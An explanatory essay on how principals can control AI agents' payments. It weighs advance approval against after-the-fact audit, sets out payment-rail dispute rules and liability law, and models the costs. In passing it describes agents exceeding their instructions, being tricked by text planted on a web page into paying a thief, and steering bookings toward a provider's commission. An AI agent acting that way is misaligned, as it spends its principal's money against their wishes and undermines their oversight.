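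Reviewing requests in batches can save time if they have something in common. Suppose a three-minute review includes two minutes spent looking up the supplier and the budget. Ten requests for the same supplier would take 30 minutes separately but only 12 minutes together. However, if the reviewer looks once a day, each request waits 12 hours on average. The US Postal Service's inspector general (USPS OIG) found that 33 of 40 employees it examined had processed payments in batches, which delayed payments and made policy violations harder for approvers to spot.

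An agent can also keep working while a request waits. In the family trip, it could choose a flight, a hotel near the beach and a car, then ask for all three approvals at once. The agent would have all three answers after four hours instead of 12. If the parent rejected the flight, the agent might have to search for the hotel and car again, but that would usually cost much less than a wrong booking.

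While a purchase waits for approval, the payment system can reserve the money for it. If an agent has a $1,000 budget and two pending orders of $600 each, reserving the money for one keeps the other from using it. Only the seller can hold the price or the item, and it can't hold stock for every agent that asks without turning away buyers who are ready to pay. Sellers' holds therefore need to expire quickly, and the reviewer has to answer before they do.

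If nobody answers an approval request, the payment system needs a default, either to pay or to refuse. Banks offer both for cheques. Chase's *Fraud protection services* describes a service called Positive Pay, in which a company uploads a list of the cheques it has written and the bank flags any that don't match. Chase returns flagged cheques unpaid if the company doesn't decide by the cutoff. In Reverse Positive Pay, the company reviews cheques above an amount it sets, and Chase pays any that the company hasn't reviewed in time. NBH Bank's *Reverse Positive Pay Exception Procedures* (2025) sets the cutoff at noon, and the bank also pays undecided cheques.

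Approving requests by default after a time limit keeps work moving, but it lets payments through unchecked when nobody is available to review them. If the limit is 24 hours, a fraudulent order sent on Friday evening goes through before anyone returns on Monday. The same can happen when a faulty agent sends hundreds of requests at once, because the reviewer won't have time to read them all.

Refusing by default protects the money but can lose the purchase or interrupt a service. It may also lengthen the queue if the agent keeps resubmitting the request. Refusal is usually the safer choice for an unfamiliar seller or a non-refundable room. For a cloud computing bill like the federal employee's, the company could approve by default if the seller and the amount match last month's, and refuse otherwise.

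## Whether a wrong payment can be undone

Auditing payments afterwards avoids the wait for approval, but the principal loses any wrongly spent money they can't recover. If an agent wastes $1,000 and the principal can recover only $600, they lose $400 even if the audit catches every error. How much they recover depends on the payment rail, the law, the seller's terms and how soon somebody audits the payment.

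### Refunds, returns and consequences

Undoing a purchase can mean reversing the payment, returning the goods or repairing the consequences, and a buyer may manage some of these but not others. Suppose a factory's agent orders the wrong seal for a pump. The supplier takes the seal back and refunds the full $90, but the pump stands idle for two days until the right seal arrives, and the refund doesn't cover the $6,000 in lost production.

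Returning the goods doesn't guarantee a refund, since a shop may take back a coat and offer only store credit. A downloaded data file can't usefully be returned, but the seller may still refund the price.

Banks and card networks deal with a wrong payment but not with its consequences. If a hotel refunds a family for a room booked for the wrong weekend, they still have to find one for the right weekend, perhaps at a higher price.

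### What each payment rail allows in the United States

Credit cards give US consumers the widest grounds for a dispute. Under Regulation Z, the federal rule on consumer credit, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorized use, according to the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*. Cardholders can also dispute a "billing error", such as a charge for goods or services they did not accept or the seller did not deliver as agreed. The CFPB's *Comment for 1026.13* gives late delivery, the wrong quantity and the wrong item as examples, but excludes complaints about the quality of something the consumer accepted.

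The consumer has 60 days from the statement to report a billing error and doesn't need to contact the seller first. The card issuer then has two complete billing cycles to investigate, and can't try to collect the disputed amount during that time. After that, the issuer can't take back a credit it gave the consumer, even if new evidence supports the seller.

*The Next AI Frontier*, a guide to purchases by AI agents from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that the card issuer reimburses the cardholder for an unauthorized charge and can then recover the money from the seller's bank through a chargeback. Issuers usually do so, and the seller then pays unless it can show that the cardholder authorized the purchase.

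Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, including debit card payments. Under eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, a consumer's liability depends on how quickly they report the problem. Someone who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning of the loss owes at most $50, and someone who waits longer may owe up to $500. A consumer who doesn't report an unauthorized transfer within 60 days of the statement can be liable without limit for later transfers that a timely report would have prevented.

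The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* lists unauthorized transfers and incorrect amounts as errors, but not disputes over goods. A guest who gets a worse hotel room than the one they booked can dispute a credit card charge under Regulation Z. If they paid by debit card, they have to rely on the card network's rules or the bank's own policy, either of which may offer more than the law requires.

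In a bank debit, the seller pulls money from the buyer's account. Nacha writes the rules for ACH, the US network that carries these debits. Under Nacha's *Differentiating Unauthorized Return Reasons*, a consumer's bank has 60 days to return a debit that the consumer never authorized, that was for the wrong amount, or that came too early. Disputes about goods and services don't qualify for these returns.

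ACH also carries payments that the buyer's bank sends to the seller. Since October 2024, the buyer's bank can ask the seller's bank to return such a payment for any reason (Hall, 2024, *Understanding New ACH Network Anti Fraud Rules*). The seller's bank must answer within 10 banking days but can refuse.

A wire is harder to reverse. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly identical form, governs wires and most commercial transfers. New York's version, *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* (New York State Senate), lets the sender cancel if the bank receives notice in time to act before it accepts the order. Once the payee's bank has accepted the order, that bank must normally agree to the cancellation, and the sender can cancel only if the order was unauthorized, was a duplicate, went to a payee who wasn't entitled to the money, or was for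 too much. The sender also has to cover the bank's expenses, including legal fees, even if the attempt fails.

This list could help a company whose agent paid the same invoice twice by wire, but not one whose agent bought the wrong machine at the agreed price.

Instant transfers leave almost no time to cancel. eCFR's *Funds Transfers Through the FedNow Service* (2022), which sets the rules for the Federal Reserve's instant payment system, requires the payee's bank to pay immediately after accepting an order. The bank can ask for more time before accepting if it has reason to suspect that the payee isn't entitled to the money. Article 4A applies to these payments too, but consumer protection law takes priority where the two conflict. CUInsight's *Fed finalizes rule to govern fund transfers over its FedNow Service* reported that the Federal Reserve referred to the "irrevocable, real-time nature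 of instant payments" when it adopted the rules.

Stablecoin payments have no comparable dispute process. Once a payment has settled on the blockchain, the buyer depends on the seller to return the money. Some issuers can freeze tokens, which may help in a theft, but they don't resolve disputes over purchases, such as whether a hotel was close enough to the beach.

| Rail | When the payment is final | Time to dispute it | Grounds | Who usually bears the loss |
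|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | Settles within days, but a dispute can reverse it | 60 days from the statement for billing errors | Unauthorized use; goods not accepted or not delivered as agreed | The seller, if the dispute succeeds |
| Debit card | Settles within days, but a dispute can reverse it | 60 days from the statement | Unauthorized or incorrect transfer; network rules may add others | The bank at first, then often the seller |
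| Bank debit from a consumer | After the return period | 60 days | No authorization, wrong amount, taken too early | The seller, if the bank returns the debit |
| Wire | When the payee's bank accepts it | No set period, and the payee's bank normally has to agree | Unauthorized, duplicate, wrong payee, overpayment | The sender, unless the cancellation succeeds |
| Instant transfer | Within seconds | As for a wire; consumers also have 60 days from the statement to report errors | As for a wire; for consumers, also unauthorized or incorrect transfers | The sender, unless an exception applies |
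| Stablecoin | When the blockchain settles it | None | None | The sender, unless the seller agrees to a refund |

### When an agent exceeds its authority

US law often holds the principal to a payment that the agent should not have made. Regulation E makes consumers liable even when someone they gave a card to goes beyond what they allowed. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, an overview by the law firm Goodwin, applies the same rule to software. According to the overview, it is largely settled between users and their banks that a transfer is presumed authorized once the user has given credentials to a human or an AI.

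An agent may not count as a "person" under the regulation, but the company that runs it does, so a bank could argue that the consumer gave the company access. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that courts have not yet applied the general law of agency to autonomous AI systems.

A consumer who switches the agent off in a shopping app may still be liable for later transfers, because the rule requires the consumer to notify the bank.

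In one example in the CFPB's guidance, a hacker steals a consumer's account details from a company the consumer shared them with, then uses them to make a transfer. That transfer counts as unauthorized. The same reasoning should protect a consumer if a thief steals their card details from an agent's provider. It is less clear whether the consumer is protected if text planted on a web page tricks the agent into paying a thief, because the consumer gave the agent access and the agent made the payment.

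Regulation Z's test for credit card use is whether the person who used the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. Actual authority is what the cardholder granted. It can include implied authority to make the choices the task requires, such as which brand of milk to buy in the weekly shop. Apparent authority is what the seller could reasonably infer from the cardholder's conduct. Goodwin argues that this standard is broad enough to cover many purchases outside the agent's instructions. Under the CFPB's commentary, a cardholder is also liable when a family member or co-worker exceeds their authority, until the cardholder notifies the issuer.

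Companies have less protection. If an issuer provides 10 or more cards for a company's employees, the issuer and the company can agree that the company will be liable for more than $50 of unauthorized charges.

Under Article 4A, whether a customer is bound by a wrong payment depends on the security procedure it agreed on with its bank. The New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* makes an order binding on the customer "whether or not authorized" if the procedure was commercially reasonable and the bank followed it in good faith. If a company's agent uses its signing key to wire $50,000 to a supplier nobody approved, and the bank verified the key as agreed, the company is generally bound by the payment.

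The bank must also have followed any written instruction from the company that restricts which orders the bank may accept. If the company had instructed the bank in writing, and in time, to refuse the agent's wires above $20,000, and their agreement allowed that instruction, the bank couldn't rely on the signature to justify a $50,000 payment. The company couldn't make this argument against the bank if the limit existed only in the agent's software.

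### The position in the EU and the UK

Neither the EU nor the UK has settled who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions. In both, payment firms must apply strong customer authentication when a user initiates an electronic payment (Freshfields, 2026). The user usually has to prove their identity in two ways, such as with a password and a phone, which is difficult when an agent buys concert tickets while the user is asleep.

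According to a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, three parts of the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 bear on whether a wrong payment can be undone. They cover the payer's consent, the payer's duty to follow the card or account terms, and liability for unauthorized payments. He thinks the main difficulty is deciding when an agent has exceeded the authority the payer gave it. In March 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates payment firms, committed to considering whether agents' payments need new rules, Payment Expert (2026) reported.

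HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) ran from July to 6 October. Lewis Silkin's *HM Treasury consults on a future proof framework for payments* (2026) reports that the Treasury asked whether the existing concepts of authentication, consent and liability for unauthorized payments still work when an agent pays. According to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*, the government also regards uncertainty over liability as a barrier to adopting AI in finance.

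The UK requires payment firms to reimburse many people who are tricked into sending a bank transfer to a fraudster. *Joint response from the Financial Conduct Authority and the Payment Systems Regulator* reports 126,000 claims for these scams between October 2024 and June 2025. But the requirement doesn't cover a family whose agent paid an honest hotel for the wrong room, because that isn't a scam.

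The EU is replacing its 2015 payment rules with a package that includes a regulation on users' rights, authentication and open banking, according to Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). The Council, which represents the member states, adopted it by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* explains that most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so not before the second half of 2028. The 2015 rules remain in place until then.

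### Authorized, delivered and wrong

A purchase can be plainly wrong and still give the buyer no good grounds for a chargeback, as the hotel in Wagman's family trip shows. Suppose the parent paid $1,400 for a non-refundable room by credit card in the United States, where the rules are most favourable to buyers.

The parent has a weak claim that the charge was unauthorized, because they gave the agent the card and told it to book a hotel, and the total was within their budget. Even if "near the beach" was a firm instruction, the agent exceeded its authority in much the same way as a family member who buys the wrong thing, and the cardholder is liable for that. Unauthorized use also requires that the cardholder received no benefit, which is hard to argue because the parent stayed in the room for a week.

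They could instead claim that the hotel did not deliver the room as agreed. That claim would work if the hotel's page had promised a five-minute walk to the beach. But if the page gave the correct address and the agent misjudged the distance, the hotel delivered what it had sold.

The parent might refuse to check in and argue that they never accepted the room. What counts as acceptance depends on state law, so the result is uncertain. But in the CFPB's example of goods not accepted, a consumer refuses a delivery because it doesn't match the contract, and this room does match its contract.

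Regulation Z also lets cardholders who have a claim against the seller, other than a tort claim, raise it against the card issuer. The parent must first try to settle the matter with the hotel, and the disputed amount must still be unpaid on the card. The purchase generally must also be above $50 and made in the parent's home state or within 100 miles of home. The larger obstacle is that the right only preserves claims the parent already has against the hotel, and the parent has none if the hotel kept its promises.

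The lack of checked bags might be easier to dispute. If the airline's agent did not disclose that its counteroffer excluded them, the parent has a complaint about the seller's conduct, and the record of that exchange is important evidence.

Otherwise, the parent's complaint is really against the company that provides the agent. Goodwin identifies this as the main unresolved question in US law. No statute settles it, so the outcome depends on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and which records survive. Goodwin gives the example of a connecting flight that meets every stated preference but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that the request implied a usable connection.

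A New York enforcement attorney argued at an industry conference in November 2026 that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026). Under that rule, a provider would pay if its agent booked a hotel farther from the beach than the customer had specified, but it might not have to pay if the customer disliked the hotel for a reason they had never mentioned.

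### What a signed mandate adds to a dispute

A signed mandate can show what the user allowed, including the price limit and the seller, so it is useful evidence if the agent pays a different seller or the price changes. For example, if a seller signed a checkout at $199 but charged $240, the charge won't match the signed checkout.

In many disputes, a signed mandate will help the seller more than the buyer. Sellers need proof of authorization to defeat a chargeback, and a valid signature on a $5,000 travel budget is good proof. A parent who signed that budget will find it harder to claim that the agent's booking was unauthorized than one who left no record.

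Even a mandate that proves the agent broke its limits may not help the principal in a claim against the bank, because the principal can be liable under both US consumer rules when an agent exceeds its authority. The mandate would be more useful in a claim against a seller that skipped a required check or an agent provider that promised to respect the limits.

Wagman points out that a signature also can't rule out a conflict of interest. If an agent's provider earns a commission from one hotel chain, the agent may book a room there that satisfies every signed constraint, even though the same money would have bought a better room elsewhere.

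The mandate is more useful if the principal also records the reasons for the request and when the agent should ask first. An arbiter can later check whether the agent followed a specific instruction such as "Ask me before booking anything non-refundable." Goodwin advises providers to keep a retrievable record of what the consumer reviewed and authorized, when, and under what conditions, because a voice prompt or a ticked box won't be enough.

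### Ways to make a purchase reversible

Someone who can't rely on the payment system to reverse a wrong payment can look for refundable terms of sale. Suppose a family can book a hotel room for $240 with a full refund if they cancel, or for $204 with no refund. The refundable rate is cheaper on average only if they are more than 15% likely to cancel, so it isn't worth buying just to protect against an agent that rarely errs.

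But the agent could book the refundable room now and let the parent check it that evening. If the choice is right and the cheaper rate is still available, the agent can rebook at $204 and cancel the first booking. The family can correct a mistake and pays extra only if the cheaper rate has gone.

Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, buyers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, but hotel bookings for specific dates are excluded. Many airlines allow free cancellation for 24 hours. An audit has to happen within these periods for the company to use them. If a company reviews its agent's travel bookings once a month, nearly every 24-hour window will have closed by the time of the review.

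Escrow keeps the money with a third party until the seller has met agreed conditions. If those conditions require only delivery, escrow protects the buyer from a seller who sends nothing, but not from an agent that orders the wrong thing. Requiring the buyer's acceptance covers both. But a dishonest buyer could then withhold acceptance to force a discount, so the arrangement needs a deadline and someone to settle disputes.

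Escrow helps most with stablecoin payments, which otherwise have no dispute process. A program on the blockchain can hold the tokens and release them once a file arrives. It can check that the file is the one the seller promised, for example by comparing hashes, but it can't check whether the principal needed it.

Delayed settlement also lets the principal inspect a purchase before paying. For example, a company with 30-day invoice terms can compare the delivery with the original request. If the supplier delivered what the agent ordered, the company may still owe the money, but it can negotiate a return before paying instead of asking for a refund afterwards.

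Software can prepare the reversal in advance, as Patil, Zhang and colleagues proposed for agents in *GoEX* (2024). They argued that people often find it easier to judge an action after seeing its result than to judge the code beforehand, provided they can undo the action. Their system pairs actions with undo steps, such as deleting a message the agent has posted. Where an action has no reliable undo, the system restricts the agent's access to limit the damage it can do.

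More recent work, such as the 2026 file system from Zhong and colleagues, holds changes back until the user accepts them, so it needs no undo step. A shopping agent can hold back a cart in this way, but not a completed order, which has already reached the seller.

Before it pays, the agent needs to find a step that would undo the completed order. For a hotel, it might record the cancellation address, the fee and the deadline. If it booked a flight, a hotel and a car, it would also need to know which bookings depend on the others, because cancelling the flight could leave the traveller with a room they can't reach. The undo step can still fail, for example if the hotel closes its cancellation service or the airline refunds only in travel credit. The agent also can't force a seller to reverse an order the way it could restore files on a file system.

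### Who pays for the refund

Every refund costs somebody money. Suppose a shop spends $190 to fill a $200 order, making $10 profit. If it refunds the order and can't resell the goods, it loses the $190. One such refund in every 100 orders reduces its profit on those orders from $1,000 to $800.

Goodwin warns that buyers who simply dislike an agent's choice have an incentive to claim a failure of delivery or acceptance. The seller then loses the sale, and too many chargebacks can lead its payment processor to penalize or drop it. Large sellers may be able to pass this risk to the agent's provider by contract, but small ones rarely have the bargaining power. Davis Wright Tremaine expects sellers who can't prove authorization to block agents with their existing fraud tools. Sellers could also raise prices or offer agents only non-refundable terms, which would make honest mistakes more expensive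 for buyers.

Wagman suggests settling liability in advance, for example by placing each loss on whoever could have prevented it most easily. When card networks introduced chip cards, they similarly made the party that had not adopted the chip bear certain losses from counterfeit cards. By this test, an honest hotel should rarely pay for an agent's misreading of "near the beach", because it never saw the instruction. The provider could have prevented the error by improving its model or adding a confirmation step. If the parent never mentioned the beach, the parent could have prevented the error by including it in the instruction.

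The test is harder to apply when several parties contributed to the loss. A provider that accepts liability will also pass the cost on to its users. If one trip in 50 leads to a loss that nobody else will refund, and those losses average $1,500, the provider has to add $30 to the price of every trip. Users who write careful instructions would then pay for the mistakes of those who don't, unless the provider charged less to people who set clear limits.

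## Comparing the costs of the two checks

A factory that buys parts can inspect each one on arrival, or use them all and repair the products that turn out faulty. The statistician W. Edwards Deming gave a rule for this choice in his 1986 book *Out of the Crisis*. Under this rule, the factory divides the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of accepting one faulty part. It should inspect every part if the share of faulty parts is higher than this ratio, and none if it is lower.

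SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) repeats two of Deming's examples. A television maker tested every circuit it bought, at $0.30 each. Repairing a finished set with a faulty circuit cost $30, so testing would have saved money only if more than 1% of circuits were faulty. Only 0.015% were, so the company was wasting about 30 cents per circuit, or $17.76 on a set with 60 circuits. In a department store, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500. The break-even rate was 0.05%, and 0.1% of transactions contained a mistake, so it was worth checking them all.

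The rule is to inspect either everything or nothing. Every inspection costs the same and prevents the same average loss, so if one is worth its cost, they all are.

### When the error rate is unknown or changing

Deming's rule assumes that the factory buys a single kind of part, tests the final product before it leaves, and has spare parts to replace faulty ones. It also assumes that a faulty part always makes the product fail the test and a good part never does. Most of these assumptions don't hold for an agent's payments. The agent buys different kinds of things, such as flights, data and hotel rooms, and no final test reveals that a hotel was a poor choice. If the agent books a flight for the wrong weekend, seats for the right one may have sold out by the time the mistake is found.

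The rule also works only if the error rate is known and stable. SPC for Excel cautions that "no inspection" still means inspecting enough parts to know that the supplier's process is under control. Papadakis, who supervised inspection technology at a manufacturer, calls this a critical assumption and says someone has to monitor the process continuously and keep out any batch made while it was unstable. In several of his factory examples, the process never became good enough for the company to stop inspecting everything.

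An agent's error rate can change overnight if its provider updates the model. A company that stopped checking because the rate was once 0.1% would not find out that it had risen to 2%.

A short record without errors still leaves an agent's error rate uncertain. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017), a post on Michel Baudin's blog, uses a formula from the mathematician Laplace for this case. If every error rate was equally plausible at the start, and n items in a row have been good, the chance that the next one is bad is 1/(n + 2). By this formula, an agent has about a 1% chance of getting the next payment wrong after 100 audited payments without errors, and about a 0.1% chance after 1,000.

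Sampling is much better at detecting a change than at keeping errors out. Baudin considers a supplier with three faulty parts in its last million. Inspecting 260 parts from a new delivery of 1,000 raises the chance that the factory receives no faulty parts from 99.6% to just 99.7%. But finding a single faulty part from this supplier is strong evidence that something has gone wrong, and Baudin would then inspect everything until the supplier fixed the problem.

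The US military's sampling standard MIL-STD-105D, which Brown and Rutemiller describe, had fixed rules for changing how strictly batches were inspected. If two of any five consecutive batches failed, inspectors had to allow fewer faults per sample. They could return to the normal limit after five good batches in a row. If the stricter limit applied for ten consecutive batches, they had to stop relying on samples. A company could treat each week of an agent's payments as a batch, and go back to approving every payment in advance after too many bad weeks.

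### A formula for approval and audit

Deming's rule assumes a single kind of check that never misses an error. A comparison of approval with audit must also account for the errors reviewers miss, the delay approval causes to good payments, and the money an audit fails to recover.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of payments that are wrong | 1% |
| L | Loss from one wrong payment | Varies |
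| c | Share of wrong payments that approval stops | 90% or 13.6% |
| h | Cost of the reviewer's time per approval | $2 |
| d | Cost of delay per payment | $1 |
| f | Share of good payments the reviewer wrongly refuses | 0 |
| V | Value of a good purchase to the principal, beyond its price | Not needed while f = 0 |
| a | Share of payments audited | 10% |
| k | Cost of one audit | $2 |
| s | Share of wrong payments the auditor recognises | 90% |
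| r | Recoverable share | 80% |

These values are illustrative. The only measured one is the 13.6% catch rate, from Anthropic's test with coding commands.

If the principal relies on approval alone, the average cost per payment is

h + d + f(1 − p)V + p(1 − c)L.

Every payment takes up the reviewer's time and waits for an answer. The reviewer refuses a share f of the good payments, which make up 1 − p of the total, and the principal loses V on each refusal. The reviewer also misses a share 1 − c of the wrong payments, and each one missed costs L.

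If the principal relies on audit alone, the average cost per payment is

ak + pL(1 − asr).

A wrong payment enters the audit sample with probability a. If it does, the auditor recognises it as wrong with probability s, and the principal then recovers a fraction r of the loss. On average, the audit recovers a fraction a × s × r of all losses.

Approval is cheaper when its total is the smaller of the two:

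h + d + f(1 − p)V + p(1 − c)L < ak + pL(1 − asr).

Moving the losses to one side and the costs of checking to the other gives

pL(c − asr) > h + d + f(1 − p)V − ak.

The left side is the extra loss that approval avoids, and the right side is the extra cost of approving. The inequality reduces to Deming's rule, p > h/L, when approval catches everything (c = 1) and causes no delay or wrongful refusals (d = f = 0), and the alternative is no check at all (a = 0). Here h/L is the cost of one inspection divided by the cost of one accepted error.

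### What the numbers give

With the values in the table, the audit recovers 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 7.2% of losses. Approval costs $3 per payment and the audit $0.20, a difference of $2.80. A reviewer who catches 90% of wrong payments therefore pays for themselves when

L > 2.80 / (0.01 × (0.9 − 0.072)), or about $338.

A reviewer who catches only 13.6% is worth the cost when L is above 2.80 / (0.01 × 0.064), or $4,375. L is the loss rather than the price, so a $60 train ticket that wastes a $900 hotel booking counts as a large payment in this comparison.

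The break-even loss changes a good deal when one input changes and the others stay the same.

| Change | Reviewer catches 90% | Reviewer catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| None | $338 | $4,375 |
| Nothing is recoverable (r = 0) | $311 | $2,059 |
| The principal audits every payment (a = 1) | $556 | Approval never pays |
| Only 0.1% of payments are wrong | $3,382 | $43,750 |
| Waiting costs $8 per payment | $1,184 | $15,313 |
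| The reviewer refuses 10% of good payments, worth $50 each | $936 | $12,109 |

If none of the lost money can be recovered, approval becomes more attractive because the audit no longer gets any of it back. This barely changes the comparison for the good reviewer, since a 10% audit recovered only 7.2% of losses. It changes the comparison much more for the inattentive reviewer, because that 7.2% was equal to more than half of the losses that reviewer prevented.

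Auditing every payment has the opposite effect. The audit then costs $2 per payment and recovers 72% of losses, so the good reviewer is worth an extra $1 only when losses are above $556. The inattentive reviewer costs more than the audit and stops only 13.6% of losses, so approval by that reviewer is more expensive however large the loss.

At a 10% rate and $50 each, wrongful refusals cost $4.95 per payment, more than the reviewer's time and the delay combined. That rate is plausible for difficult requests, because the volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues refused between 8% and 14% of the legitimate ones.

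### Four ways to check a payment

The 10% audit in this example is never the cheapest plan if its only purpose is to recover money. Auditing one more payment costs $2 and recovers an average of 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.8 × L, which is more than $2 when L is above $278. By Deming's reasoning, the principal should then audit every payment, and should audit none when L is below $278.

The principal can also use both checks, reviewing each payment in advance and then auditing all those that went through. This table gives the average cost per payment under each plan, with the other inputs unchanged.

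| Plan | L = $100 | L = $400 | L = $1,000 | L = $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | $1.00 | $4.00 | $10.00 | $50.00 |
| Audit of every payment | $2.28 | $3.12 | $4.80 | $16.00 |
| Approval, catching 90% | $3.10 | $3.40 | $4.00 | $8.00 |
| Approval, catching 90%, then audit | $5.01 | $5.09 | $5.26 | $6.38 |
| Approval, catching 13.6% | $3.86 | $6.46 | $11.64 | $46.20 |
| Approval, catching 13.6%, then audit | $5.24 | $5.96 | $7.42 | $17.09 |

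With a good reviewer, the cheapest plan is no check at $100, an audit at $400, approval at $1,000 and both at $5,000. With an inattentive reviewer, a full audit is cheapest at $400, $1,000 and $5,000, and adding approval lowers the total cost only when losses exceed roughly $7,900.

The rows with both checks are probably too optimistic. They assume that the auditor recognises 90% of the errors the reviewer missed, but those are likely to be harder to recognise. However, an auditor who sees the delivered goods has evidence that the reviewer did not.

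### What the formula leaves out

The formula compares averages, which is reasonable for losses the principal can absorb. Suppose a small company has $50,000 in the bank and one payment in 20,000 could lose all of it. The average loss is $2.50 per payment. With a good reviewer, approval would reduce that loss by about $2.07 more than a 10% audit would, which is less than the extra $2.80 approval costs. The company should probably pay for approval anyway, because a single bad payment would bankrupt it.

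Wrong payments also tend to occur in clusters, since one faulty update or misread instruction affects every similar purchase. This makes a prompt audit more valuable than the formula implies. Suppose a fault would cause 100 wrong payments before anyone noticed by chance. If the company immediately reviews a 10% sample and the auditor recognises 90% of errors, each wrong payment has a 9% chance of discovery, so the auditor finds one after about 11 on average. If the company then stops the agent, it avoids about 89 of the 100 losses, even if it can't recover any of the other 11 (r = 0), a case in which the formula gives the audit no value.

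A refused request can expose the same fault sooner than an audit would. Even a reviewer who catches only 13.6% of errors would refuse a mistaken request after about seven of them. But the refusal helps with later payments only if somebody asks why the agent made the request.

The formula treats c as a constant, but reviewers tire. At the 17% catch rate of Anthropic's testers early in their sessions, approval beats the 10% audit when losses exceed $2,857. At their later rate of 5%, the reviewer stops a smaller share of losses than the audit recovers, so approval is never the better choice. The same employee's reviews can be worth the money for the first 20 requests of the day but not by the sixtieth. Deming's reason for inspecting everything or nothing doesn't hold for human approval, because each extra request makes the reviewer worse at judging the rest.

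Finally, the formula omits what the principal learns about p from an audit. A tenfold error in p moves the break-even loss tenfold, from $338 to $3,382 in the example, and a principal who has never audited an agent could easily be wrong by that much. Getting a better estimate of p is the main argument for the 10% sample, which the formula alone would not justify. Advance approval also provides some evidence about p, but if the reviewer approves nearly everything, nearly every payment will look fine in the record.

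Economists have modelled this kind of learning for government regulation. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) models an activity for which more information about harm appears only after it has begun, when stopping it is costly. A hotel booking has the same problem, since the family learns most about the hotel after paying. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) considers activities that a regulator can approve, or withdraw after bad news, and concludes that advance authorization should be lenient whenever it is used.

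*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a two-stage policy for AI systems with uncertain risks. The regulator first decides whether a system needs a limited trial, then uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. A company can run a similar trial on a new agent by giving it a small budget for a month and auditing every payment. At the end of the month, the company has an estimate of p, and its losses can't exceed the budget by much.

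### Shavell's four determinants

Governments face a similar choice over accidents. They can regulate safety in advance or let injured people sue afterwards, which economists call liability. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations that determine which is better: who knows more about the risk, whether the party at fault can pay for the harm, whether it is likely to be sued, and how much each system costs to run. When an agent makes payments, the principal is both the regulator and the potential victim, while the agent and its provider are the parties that may cause harm.

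Liability has an advantage over regulation when the party taking the risk understands it better than the regulator does. Shavell gives the example of someone chopping down a tree in their own backyard. A regulator knows little about how likely that tree is to hit the neighbour's garage, so any general rule would be too strict for some trees and too lax for others. A principal's fixed spending limit has the same weakness. A $200 limit may be too strict for a supplier the company has used for ten years and too generous for an unknown shop.

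The analogy is weaker when a person approves each order, because they see the order and can treat the two sellers differently. Shavell's example also doesn't capture how knowledge is divided between the agent and the person it buys for. The agent may have read 50 hotel pages, but only the parent knows that the grandmother can't walk far.

Regulation has an advantage over liability when whoever causes harm can't pay for it. A person or firm that could cause $10 million of harm but owns only $1 million has too little to lose, so it will take too little care. An AI agent owns nothing, so for the agent itself this consideration entirely favours checks in advance. But the agent's provider has money and can improve the agent, so liability can work through the provider if its contract doesn't exclude such losses and it is large enough to pay for them.

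The chance that those who cause harm won't be sued also favours regulation. Shavell's examples are pollution and illness, where victims may never learn who harmed them or may each lose too little to bother suing. Wrong payments can similarly go unchallenged if nobody audits them. If an auditor checks a 10% sample and recognises 90% of the errors in it, 91% of wrong payments still go unnoticed. A provider that has to refund only the errors its customers find has little reason to prevent the rest.

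Liability costs less to administer than regulation because a court is needed only after harm has occurred, while a regulator has to check everyone. Approving 10,000 payments in advance at $3 each costs $30,000, however few are wrong. Auditing a sample of 1,000 payments costs $2,000, even if none are wrong. Investigating only when an employee complains about a purchase is closer to a lawsuit and cheaper still, but nobody complains about an overpriced data file they never knew the agent bought.

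The analogy fails most seriously on incentives. Liability reduces accidents because people take more care when they expect to pay for the harm. Like Becker's fines, liability can have this effect on an agent's payments only if the deployer or the provider bears some of the loss.

### The case for using both

Shavell also worked out when to combine regulation with liability, in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). Each party spends x on care and causes harm h with probability P(x), which falls as x rises. The best x for society minimises

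x + P(x)h.

A party that expects to be sued with probability q, and can pay no more than its assets y, instead minimises

x + P(x) × q × min(h, y).

If q is less than 1, or if the harm h is greater than the party's assets y, the party takes too little care. But parties that could cause more harm still take more care, up to the point where the harm equals their assets. A regulator who can't observe h has to set one minimum standard for everyone, based on the average party.

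When regulation and liability both apply, everyone meets the regulator's minimum standard, and the more dangerous parties exceed it because they fear a lawsuit. The regulator can then lower the standard, which spares the safer parties some unnecessary expense. In Shavell's numerical example, an accident causes between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and the best standard without liability requires each party to spend $86.12 on care.

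| Party's assets | Chance of a suit after harm | Best standard alongside liability |
|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 |

In the top row, only parties that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm spend just the minimum. In the bottom row, the threat of a suit is too weak to make anyone spend more than $86.12, so liability adds nothing to the effect of the standard.

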